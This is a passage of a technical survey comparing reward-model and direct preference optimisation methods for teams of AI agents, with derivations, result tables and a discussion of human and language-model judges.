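The explanation for travel is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset dilutes the few good plans. But if the method picks a fixed number of the best pairs, a larger pool can only raise the scores of the pairs it picks. If it picks a fixed share, their average quality should stay about the same. Dilution would make sense if the later pairs were worse than the earlier ones, or if the method kept more of the weak pairs as the dataset grew.

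#### Three agents with the same number of pairs

A team of three probably needs more comparisons than a team of two, but Liu and colleagues gave both the same number. After training, the team of three scored 4.3 points lower than the team of two on function calls and 2.1 points higher on travel. The standard errors are roughly 4 points for function calls and 6 for travel, so neither result clearly shows which team is better.

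The earlier calculation about team labels suggests roughly how many more comparisons the harder credit assignment could require. A team label is right about a given member 75% of the time with two agents and 70% with three. The information in a label that is right with probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $(2p-1)^2$, so a team of three needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same information about each member. That would mean 26 pairs instead of 16, before allowing for the longer text the reward model has to process.

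## Tests against training without a separate reward model

In MARLHF, the agents learn from the comparisons only through a reward model, which may be inaccurate, outdated or open to exploitation. Direct preference training instead treats the agents' own action probabilities, or their estimates of future reward, as an implicit reward and fits that to the comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that MARLHF generally produces better teams of language models, whereas results from two studies of teams trained on recorded games favour direct training.

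### Deriving the MADPO loss

Liu and colleagues call their direct method multi-agent direct preference optimisation (MADPO). It extends DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for single language models in 2023. The goal is the same as in MARLHF, so the best policy is too. With its normalising factor $Z$ written out, it is

$$\pi^*(\mathbf a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a)\,e^{\widetilde R(\mathbf a)/\eta}.$$

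Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$\widetilde R(\mathbf a) = \eta \log\frac{\pi^*(\mathbf a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a)} + \eta\log Z .$$

The factor $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for text. But it is the same for all answers to one task, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. MADPO then puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$:

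$$\mathcal L_{\text{MADPO}} = -\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(\eta\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf a^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf a^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf a^l)} .$$

This loss is the reward model's loss with the agents substituted for the reward model. Minimising it trains the agents directly, so there is no second stage. If a task has several turns, the loss uses the product of the turns' probabilities.

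In a decentralised team, the joint probability is a product over agents, so its logarithm is a sum and $\Delta$ splits into one term per agent:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i}\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i^w\mid h_i^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a_i^w\mid h_i^w)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i^l\mid h_i^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a_i^l\mid h_i^l)} .$$

The gradient for agent $i$ is $-\eta\,\mathbb E[\sigma(-\eta\Delta)\nabla\Delta_i]$. Each agent moves towards its own half of the winning answer and away from its own half of the losing one. The factor $\sigma(-\eta\Delta)$ scales the step for the whole team.

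The split doesn't solve credit assignment. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, $\Delta_1 = 40$ and $\Delta_2 = -10$. The total is 30, the loss is 0.049, and the step size has fallen from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.047. The pair has almost no further effect on training, even though the second agent has moved towards the losing answer. MADPO also raises the probability of the second agent's half of the winning answer even if it was worse than that agent's half of the losing one.

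### What separate agents cannot represent

The derivation assumes that the agents can represent the best policy $\pi^*$. A single model that writes the whole answer may come close to representing it, but agents that write separately often can't.

In a version of the coding task, a helper that returns a list and one that returns a count are equally good. The program earns 1 point if the main function is written for what the helper returns, and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a reference model that picks at random, about half of the programs sampled from $\pi^*$ use lists in both functions, and almost all the rest use counts in both. Two agents choosing independently can't produce that mixture, because if each picks a list half the time, half of their programs fail.

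The implicit reward has the same limitation because it is a sum of one term per agent, like the additive reward model that reached only 6 points out of 10 in the theory section. If the comparisons cover all four combinations equally, the best additive fit gives all four the same reward, and the team learns nothing. MARLHF's reward model takes both functions as input together, so it can learn that agreement matters. Once the agents happen to favour lists, training on that reward makes them favour lists more.

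Fresh comparisons can also make MADPO work here. If each agent happens to choose lists 60% of the time, 36% of programs use lists throughout and 16% use counts throughout. Lists then win 69% of the comparisons decided by one agent's choice. An exact fit to these comparisons makes each agent choose lists more than 99.9% of the time. This may partly explain why MADPO's pass rate on code rose from 23.0% to 58.5% when Liu and colleagues collected pairs in rounds instead of all at once. The same change raised MARLHF's pass rate by 13 percentage points.

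The assumption is even stronger in tasks with several turns, because $\pi^*$ then assigns a probability to each complete history, including environment responses that the agents don't control. If a team wins through luck, the loss treats its actions as good. This would matter in StarCraft but hardly matters in single-turn tasks.

### MADPO against MARLHF

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for the two methods, plus their single-agent versions. All scores are percentages averaged over five runs.

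| System | Method | Summaries | Code pass rate | Function calls | Travel pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | None | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Decentralised | MARLHF | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Decentralised | MADPO | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Centralised | MARLHF | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Centralised | MADPO | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Single agent | RLHF | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 |
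| Single agent | DPO | 88.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 |

MARLHF leads on three of the four tasks with decentralised teams, while each method leads on two with centralised teams. By the same rough calculation as for the main results, both differences on code and the centralised difference on travel are well within one standard error. The two differences on function calls are each about two standard errors, and those on summaries are probably real, since there are 250 test posts. On both of these tasks, however, one method leads with decentralised teams and the other with centralised teams.

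That leaves one large result in MARLHF's favour, the 29-point gap on travel between the decentralised teams. MARLHF improved its team by only 4.3 points, while MADPO made its team 24.7 points worse than no training, and none of the MADPO team's plans met both the budget and the user's wishes. "MARLHF is less likely to badly harm a team" would be a fairer summary than "MARLHF generally does better". The single-agent results also support this, since DPO did worse than the untrained model on both code and travel.

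Liu and colleagues observed that MADPO's training on travel collapsed partway through, but they don't identify the cause. One possible cause is that the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the winning and losing plans. Suppose the winning plan's log-ratio falls to −2 and the losing plan's to −10. The loss improves from 0.693 to 0.371, although the winning plan is now about seven times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to plans outside the comparisons, which could be worse than either. MARLHF samples and scores new plans at every update, so it may detect when they are worse. Plotting the probability of the winning plans during training would show whether this happened.

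MADPO takes less compute than MARLHF because it needs no reward model and samples new attempts only to collect comparisons. Training the decentralised teams on summaries took 7 hours with MADPO and 15 with MARLHF on one GPU of the same type. The difference on function calls was small, at 9 hours compared with 10.

### Learning by copying winners

Under MARLHF, the comparator's text affects the agents only through the reward model. MADPO trains the agents directly to copy the winning text in each comparison, including when the comparator wrote it.

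This probably explains why MADPO gained more when DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the other half of each pair. Its scores rose by 6.9 points on code, 7.1 on function calls and 5.9 on travel, while MARLHF's barely changed. None of these gains alone exceeds two standard errors. Still, with DeepSeek as the comparator, MADPO had the higher average on every task except travel, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the choice of comparator, which is not part of either method. On summaries, both methods did much worse with DeepSeek than with the default comparator.

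A centralised comparator is less useful if decentralised agents can't use what it writes. With one, MADPO's decentralised team passed only 16.5% of the code tests, because each agent copied half of a program that a single model had written as a whole. Liu and colleagues argue that such comparators hurt MARLHF more because its two stages amplify the error. The scores support this on three tasks, but on code MADPO lost slightly more than MARLHF (42.3 points against 40.7).

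Copying also explains why MADPO works better with recent data. An old comparison between two mediocre programs can still teach a reward model what makes one program better than another, but MADPO would pull the agents back towards the better of the two, which may be worse than what they write now. The best multiplier for older pairs was between 0 and 0.2 for MADPO on most tasks, compared with more than 0.5 for MARLHF. At 0.2, pairs from the current round have 80% of the total weight by the fourth round, and those from the first have less than 1%. Travel was the exception because the team had deteriorated by the later rounds, which made older pairs better examples. On that task, MADPO did best when all the pairs came from before training (46.8%).

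### O-MAPL: comparisons of values

O-MAPL, by Bui and colleagues, learns estimates of future reward instead of fitting a reward network, although Liu and colleagues list it among the methods that fit one. Like the later IMAP method, it learns joint-action values $Q$ and state values $V$, which imply a reward of $Q(s,\mathbf a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')]$. O-MAPL sums this implied reward over each recorded attempt and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula.

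Three updates alternate during training:

1. The first changes $Q$ so that the preferred attempts get higher totals. An extra term discourages extreme implied rewards, which also pins down the constant that comparisons leave open.
2. Another keeps $V$ consistent with $Q$. $V$ has to equal $\beta\log\sum_{\mathbf a}\mu(\mathbf a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,\mathbf a)/\beta}$, a soft maximum over the actions that the recorded policy $\mu$ takes, with $\beta$ controlling how closely the team stays to that policy.
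3. Each agent then imitates its recorded actions with weight $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action valued 1 point above $V$ counts 2.7 times, and one valued 1 point below counts 0.37 times.

Both values are weighted sums of terms for the individual agents. Bui and colleagues prove that this makes the preference objective concave in the agents' values, which rules out inferior local optima. But neural networks produce those values, and the objective is not concave in the networks' parameters. The proof therefore helps explain the choice of a simple sum, but it does not guarantee stable training.

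Bui and colleagues object to two-stage training because it needs many comparisons to cover the states and actions, and because a mismatch between the stages can harm the policy. Their two-stage baseline fits a reward model and then runs OMIGA, an algorithm that learns from recorded data. All methods learned from 2,000 pairs of attempts for each of 19 StarCraft maps and 1,000 pairs for each of three simulated robots. The labels in the table come from a rule that prefers the attempt from the better of two datasets. The StarCraft scores are percentages of games won, and the robot scores are total rewards.

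| Task | Imitating winners | Two-stage | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corridor* | 89.3 | 49.0 | 93.2 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 38.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| Protoss, 20 against 20 | 39.8 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Zerg, 20 against 20 | 19.9 | 5.7 | 24.8 |
| Mean of all 19 maps | 25.8 | 24.4 | 35.1 |
| *Hopper* | 808 | 890 | 1,114 |
| *HalfCheetah* | 4,120 | 4,234 | 4,382 |

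O-MAPL beat the two-stage baseline on all 22 tasks. The reported standard deviations are around 20 points on most maps, with four seeds, so few of the individual gaps are convincing, but a lead on every task is unlikely to be due to chance.

Its implications for reward models are less clear. On average, the two-stage teams won slightly fewer games than teams that just imitated the preferred attempts, and they did worse than imitation on all six maps with 20 agents. Either the learned reward was poor or OMIGA failed to use it. Training OMIGA on the true reward with the same data would have distinguished these explanations, but Bui and colleagues don't report such a run.

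A simpler direct method, which adds the agents' values with equal weights instead of learned ones, also performed well, winning 32.5% of games on average. So most of O-MAPL's advantage over the two-stage baseline doesn't depend on how it combines the agents' values.

### Agent-aware direct preference optimisation

Kou and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call preference-behaviour mismatch. They attribute it partly to team labels that hide good individual play, and partly to the instability of training the reward and the policy separately. Their method, AMADPO, keeps a separate model but doesn't train the agents to maximise its output.

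The model learns from 500 pairs with labels for the team and for each agent. It then labels another 3,000 pairs and scores every agent in every attempt. AMADPO fits the agents to the labels in nearly the same way as MADPO, with each agent's log-ratio averaged over the steps and multiplied by an importance weight:

$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the agent's score and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. With $\tau = 1$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In the losing attempt, the signs of the scores are reversed, so the best agent gets 0.09 and the worst 0.67.

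The loss always pushes agents away from the losing attempt. Reversing the weights only makes it push good agents away less, although Kou and colleagues describe this as learning from good agents in both attempts. The reversal still helped on the *8m_vs_9m* map with low-quality data, where the average return was 9.46 with it and 6.82 without it.

The experiments cover 12 StarCraft maps with two datasets each. Kou and colleagues mixed agents of different skill in the same team to create teams whose labels hide good play. Each two-stage baseline trains ICQ on one of four reward models, all of which also received the agent labels. The table gives average returns for some of the datasets, with MAPT as the baseline's reward model.

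| Map and data | Imitation | ICQ, true reward | ICQ, learned reward | AMADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *8m*, low | 3.31 | 5.00 | 0.17 | 9.83 |
| *8m*, medium | 4.43 | 11.54 | 2.70 | 14.97 |
| *MMM2*, low | 2.66 | 6.37 | 6.10 | 6.58 |
| *10m_vs_11m*, medium | 5.06 | 8.95 | 10.10 | 9.13 |
| *Corridor*, medium | 6.66 | 10.40 | 0.63 | 13.70 |

AMADPO had a higher average return than the best of the four two-stage baselines on 20 of the 24 datasets, and than ICQ with the true reward on 19. However, ICQ with MAPT's reward did worse than plain imitation on 14 datasets. On *8m*, training with each of the four reward models gave the same return, 0.17 with low-quality data and 2.7 with medium-quality data. Four differently built reward models are unlikely to share the same mistakes, so the policy training probably collapsed in the same way each time.

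The undetermined constant in the learned reward could cause such a collapse, since a negative constant makes losing quickly attractive. If so, standardising the rewards might repair the baseline. The imitation scores for *5m_vs_6m* and *8m_vs_9m* are identical, including the spread, so the results table may also contain errors.

Kou and colleagues also tested direct methods, which train no separate reward model. A multi-agent version of contrastive preference learning beat ICQ with MAPT's reward on 17 datasets but beat AMADPO on only 3. Their results are therefore evidence against maximising a learned reward on recorded data, and for training a separate model to interpret the comparisons.

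### Why the studies disagree

The most important difference is probably whether the agents can try new behaviour. A reward model can score any number of attempts that no annotator has seen, and MARLHF uses it this way throughout training. Even when Liu and colleagues collected all the comparisons in advance, the MARLHF agents kept generating new answers, and MARLHF still beat MADPO on code, function calls and travel. In the recorded games the agents can't try anything, so a two-stage method has to estimate the results of actions outside the data, where both the reward model and the value estimates are unreliable. O-MAPL and AMADPO are safer because they mostly reweight recorded actions.

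The IMAP results support this explanation, since a baseline close to O-MAPL did worse than the ordinary two-stage method when the StarCraft agents could generate new games.

O-MAPL and MADPO also handle different kinds of action. An agent on these StarCraft maps has between 11 and 70 actions, so a network can give each a value. This is impractical when the actions are whole texts, so MADPO has to use log-probabilities, which may have many side effects. O-MAPL's success is therefore little evidence about MADPO, although neither uses a reward model.

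#### Representation and sample size

Theory for single models also suggests that neither approach should always perform better. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) separate what the models can represent from what they can learn with limited data. If training finds the exact optimum, RLHF, DPO or an online version of DPO can each perform best, depending on whether the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. Online DPO can beat both RLHF and standard DPO when the reward model and policy classes are equivalent and share the same limits. For the limited-data setting, they construct a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs significantly fewer samples than DPO.

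Decentralised agents are a natural example of limited policies, because they can't coordinate their choices, whereas the reward model takes their joint answer as input. This should hurt MADPO most where the agents need a convention, and less when a single model writes everything. The function-call results fit this pattern. MADPO was 7.1 points behind in the decentralised system and 9.8 points ahead in the centralised one. On summaries, each agent can learn its preferred length separately, so an additive reward is nearly good enough, and MADPO did well. The travel results don't fit, because MADPO did badly even though the prompts already divide the work. DPO also did badly there with a single agent, so something other than coordination must be wrong.

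The implicit reward may also generalise poorly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for single models. An implicit reward is a sum over the words of an answer, so raising the reward of a good travel plan means making its particular restaurants and hotels more likely. That may help little with a trip to another city. A separate reward model gives one score to the whole plan, and could more easily learn that the restaurant has to be in the city where the travellers are that day. Comparing how well both kinds of reward rank plans for new trips would test this for teams.

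An experiment based on AMADPO could show what the reward model contributes in MARLHF. Researchers would train the usual reward model on Liu and colleagues' 16 pairs, use it to label thousands of new pairs of the agents' own attempts, and train MADPO on those. If MADPO then matched MARLHF, the reward model's benefit would come from providing many more labelled attempts. If MADPO still ruined the travel team's performance, the direct loss would be the cause.

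## Studies that use human or language-model judges

Nearly all the teams described so far learned from labels that a program computed, often from the same reward that later scored the team. Their results therefore usually show the best case. Labels from people could produce much worse teams, particularly when the judges have to follow several agents at once. A study with "human" in its title may still have used computed labels.

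### Advice from people who watched the team

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three simulated cooks to chop vegetables, combine them into a salad and deliver it. After about 5,000 games, training paused while a person watched videos of the team and wrote advice in ordinary language. This happened at most five times during training.

The person gives instructions and doesn't compare attempts. GPT-4o works out which cook each instruction concerns, then fills in a template to make a reward function. If the person writes that the red chef should fetch the onion, that chef receives

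$$R = -\lVert x_{\text{chef}} - x_{\text{onion}} \rVert_2,$$

which rises as the chef gets closer to the onion. The new reward joins the fixed reward and any earlier advice in a weighted sum. If the team then improves on the fixed reward, the newest advice gains weight, and otherwise it loses weight. M3HF therefore can't replace a fixed reward, because it needs one both to train the team and to check the advice.

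The table shows average returns and standard deviations for the three-vegetable salad in a kitchen with a partition.

| Training | Return |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward only | 27.4 ± 4.9 |
| Fixed reward plus a bonus for picking up or chopping food | 94.9 ± 10.7 |
| Advice at the start only | 43.1 ± 10.3 |
| Advice turned directly into rewards, without parsing | 45.3 ± 5.2 |
| Parsed advice, weights not adjusted to results | 68.7 ± 4.1 |
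| Full method | 102.7 ± 10.8 |
| Full method, in the comparison with bonuses | 164.8 ± 1.2 |

The advice clearly helped, but it's uncertain whether it did better than a simple bonus written in advance. Wang and colleagues report two scores for the advice on the same task, 102.7 and 164.8, without explaining the difference. With three runs each, the lead of 102.7 over the bonus's 94.9 is less than one standard error. A score of 164.8 would be decisively better, and the agents reached it after only 400 of the 1,000 training iterations. Two other bonuses ended near 34, so the result also depends on how good the reward designer is.

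The researchers don't report how many people gave advice, so it's hard to know whether other people's advice would work as well. They simulated the low-quality advice. Their example contains false praise for completing two salads and a statement that there was nothing to improve. A team trained with such advice did slightly worse than one trained on the fixed reward alone. However, false praise contains no instruction that could become a harmful reward. Advice to send all three cooks to the same chopping board would be a harder test.

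Wang and colleagues also prove that bad advice can lower the team's return by only a bounded amount, assuming accurate measurements and near-perfect training after each change. With their discount of 0.99, the bound after the first helpful piece of advice is at least half the largest possible return, which is too loose to be of much practical use.

### Twenty players and no human labels

In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) had twenty people each play a cooking game with a computer-controlled helper. In one version, they chose their own actions and had to adapt to the helper. In the other, they received a plan, and the game highlighted each recommended action.

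All 20 people finished the task with the plan, compared with 12 without it. Ten of those 12 fetched their own bowl instead of using the one the helper had put out. Only six people used the helper's bowl, and two of them finished. Average playing time was 93 seconds without the plan and 46 seconds with it. Everyone played both versions, apparently starting without the plan, so practice may explain part of the difference.

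Participants also rated how demanding it was to predict the helper's actions, on a scale from 1 (much more demanding without the plan) to 7 (much more demanding with it), where 4 means no difference. The average was 3.3, about 1.8 standard errors below 4, which is only weak evidence that following even one partner takes extra effort.

None of these people labelled training data. In the experiments with learned rewards, a script computed the labels from a reward function, and a trained policy played the human partner. The AI agents did well when this simulated partner always followed one known policy, but worse when it switched between three. They did far worse when the training program lacked the partner's actions and filled in random ones. A real judge would have a similar problem, because a comparison of joint behaviour isn't very useful if it shows the partner acting in a way they never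 would.

### A fleet of boats and an automatic judge

*Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses no human judges. Five simulated unmanned boats defend an island against five faster attackers. The boats first train on a fixed reward until they succeed in 85.3% of episodes. A non-human annotator then marks each defending boat in an episode as good or poor, and a reward model learns to score every good boat above every poor one, so three good boats and two poor ones give six comparisons. The boats then continue training on the fixed reward plus $\lambda$ times the learned reward.

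Kim and colleagues sort feedback by whether it concerns a single agent, interactions between agents, or the whole team. For a single agent, the judge might check whether a boat stays inside a permitted area. For interactions, the judge might check whether boats cross each other's paths, and for the team, whether each boat has taken on a different attacker.

The labels are rule-based, although the paper calls its annotator a language-model evaluator. ChatGPT only wrote the script, which applied preset criteria to the episode logs. The script also measured how well the trained boats met each criterion. All the figures in the table are percentages.

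| Criterion | Reward model accuracy, team labels | Reward model accuracy, agent labels | Criterion met, before and after | Island defended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the area | 99.9 | 99.9 | 67.7 → 72.4 | 84.7 |
| Don't cross paths | 80.6 | 99.3 | 38.6 → 45.0 | 89.5 |
| One attacker per boat | 84.0 | 94.7 | 51.6 → 59.9 | 88.7 |

Agent labels made the reward model much more accurate when the judgement depended on several boats. Kim and colleagues didn't train a team with the team-label models, so it's unclear how much the greater accuracy improved the boats' behaviour. Even with almost perfect reward models, the boats met the criteria only 5 to 8 percentage points more often. The improvement in defending the island could partly come from longer training, since the study didn't compare the boats with a team that trained equally long on the fixed reward alone.

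When the weight $\lambda$ was 5 or less, the defence stayed about as successful as before, but at 25 or more its success rate fell to 0% on both criteria that Kim and colleagues plotted. The labels contain no information about protecting the island, and a boat can stay inside the permitted area while attackers sail past. The learned reward was useful here as an addition to the fixed reward, but it would have been a very poor replacement.

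The labels are also limited to comparing boats within the same episode. If all five boats do well in one episode and all five do badly in another, neither episode produces a comparison.

### Language models as judges

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the human adviser with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that can process video. It received one frame per second of the recordings that people watched. Its comments sounded like a person's, but they helped the team little and were often too vague to turn into a reward (for example, advice to improve coordination). Newer models may well do better.

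Bui and colleagues' StarCraft experiments compared rule-based labels with labels from a language model. Teams trained on the language model's labels performed better in three of the four Protoss and Terran tasks. Those gains are between 2.3 and 4.6 standard errors, so they are probably real, but the language model also had more information than the rule.

A fair test would give both annotators the same summary of each game and count how often they disagree. People could then judge the disputed pairs. This would also show whether the language model makes scattered mistakes or repeats the same one, which matters for the reward model.

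### Random mistakes and lasting disagreement

Suppose a careful judge prefers an attempt with probability $p$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels then flips at random. The attempt now wins with probability

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and 20% of labels flipped, $p'$ is 0.77. The gap between the two learned rewards shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21, but the better attempt still gets the higher reward. Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels needed, by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 2.8 for 20%.

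These mistakes add to the credit assignment problem. In the earlier calculation, a correct team label was right about a given member of a three-agent team 70% of the time. If 20% of the labels flip, this figure falls to 62%.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of random labeling mistakes by changing up to 10% of their labels. The reward model's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for crossing paths and from 94.7% to 91.0% for dividing up the attackers. They didn't train boats with these less accurate reward models, so the effect on the team is unknown.

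*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated a more varied group of judges for single-agent learning. All 100 annotators were scripts rather than people. They differed in how randomly they chose, how large a difference they needed to see before stating a preference, and how often they made mistakes (up to 20% of the time). Some also gave too much weight to the end of a clip. The most short-sighted gave a reward ten steps before the end only 11% as much weight as one at the end.

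Xue and colleagues stabilised training by limiting how much the reward model's internal representations could vary and by combining several models, giving more weight to those with higher confidence. They report better results than an existing method on all their robot tasks. But every scripted judge followed the same true reward, so the experiment tested how differences in skill affect training, but not differences in what people want.

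When supervisors have different goals, their combined comparisons can be impossible for any reward function to fit. For example, three supervisors might rank a team's plans in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three plans the same reward, although every supervisor has a clear favourite. More labels from the same people wouldn't help. Somebody has to decide how to weigh the supervisors' goals, which is again a form of reward design.

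### People don't just add up rewards

The usual reward-model loss assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about whether the decisions were good and where they lead. They propose to model choices with regret, the amount of achievable reward that a clip's decisions give up. Without chance events, this is

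$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big],$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent can still earn from state $s$.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*$ is −5. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a summed reward of −2 and ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2-3) = 0$. A clip of two steps away from the goal has the same summed reward but ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is 4. The summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, whereas the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the clip that approaches the goal.

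Knox and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, to compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better policies.

They also show that labels based on summed reward can hide whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 points and winning a prize. If labels always favour the higher total, they rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11. Labels based on regret distinguish the two cases because they reflect the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. A partner's unpredictable choices can look much like such a gamble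 to one member of a team.

Comparing two attempts by regret or by summed reward leads to the same choice if both attempts start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. So the difference should matter little for the finished answers that teams of agents produce in Liu and colleagues' study. It could matter for methods such as MAGPIE, whose annotators compare short stretches of play.

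#### Teaching people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to change how people make comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants the true rewards of a delivery game and tested several ways of encouraging them to base their comparisons on either summed reward or regret.

In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward on the screen, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs of clips. Showing either quantity made people's choices follow it more closely. This method can be used only when the true reward is known.

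Training judges is more practical than showing them the quantity on screen. Groups of ten people learned to calculate either regret or summed reward, then judged 50 pairs each without seeing it displayed. Both kinds of training brought people's choices closer to the intended model. The rewards learned after regret training also produced near-optimal behaviour more often, but those learned after summed-reward training performed comparatively poorly, even though the labels fitted the model better. One possible reason, suggested by the gamble, is that more consistent labels can contain less information about the size of a difference.

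When people trained in one game and judged clips from another, only the summed-reward training still had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training followed by a new game was too tiring, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Simply rewording the question helped only in some cases.

### Following several agents at once

These experiments with human judges involved a single vehicle. In a team, a judge who rates an action by its regret must also assume something about what the other agents will do next. For example, a cook who places an onion beside an idle partner makes a good decision only if the partner will pick it up. One judge may imagine an ideal partner and another the partner in the video, so they may disagree even if they share the same goal.

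A judge may also fail to watch everyone. The earlier calculation about team labels gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If $n$ agents contribute equally and independently but the judge considers only $k$ of them, the judge picks the better team attempt with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

For a team of five, this is 72% when the judge follows two agents and 85% when the judge follows four. If the judge always follows the same agents, the mistakes are not random, and the labels contain no information about the other agents, however many comparisons the judge makes. This would probably most affect agents in supporting roles, such as a boat that drives an attacker towards a teammate. Mu and colleagues simulated an overloaded judge with random labels, which leaves out this bias.

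Judging one agent at a time reduces the judge's load but takes longer. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each reward model, and an episode lasts up to 300 simulated seconds. Watching them all once at ten times normal speed could take a person up to 83 hours, or 417 if each episode were replayed for every defending boat. Wang and colleagues avoid most of this work by asking for a few written comments, which can name the agent and the problem. In five-player football, people usually watched one minute of video, covering 20 of the match's 90 minutes. The trained team won more often than the baselines, but the people commenting could have missed problems that arise only later in a match.

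An experiment could measure the effect of this load directly. People would judge recorded attempts by teams of two, three and five agents, and researchers would compare those judgments with labels computed from a known reward. One team would train on the human labels, and another on computed labels with random mistakes added at the same rate. If the team trained on human labels did worse, that would show that the pattern of people's mistakes matters as well as their number.
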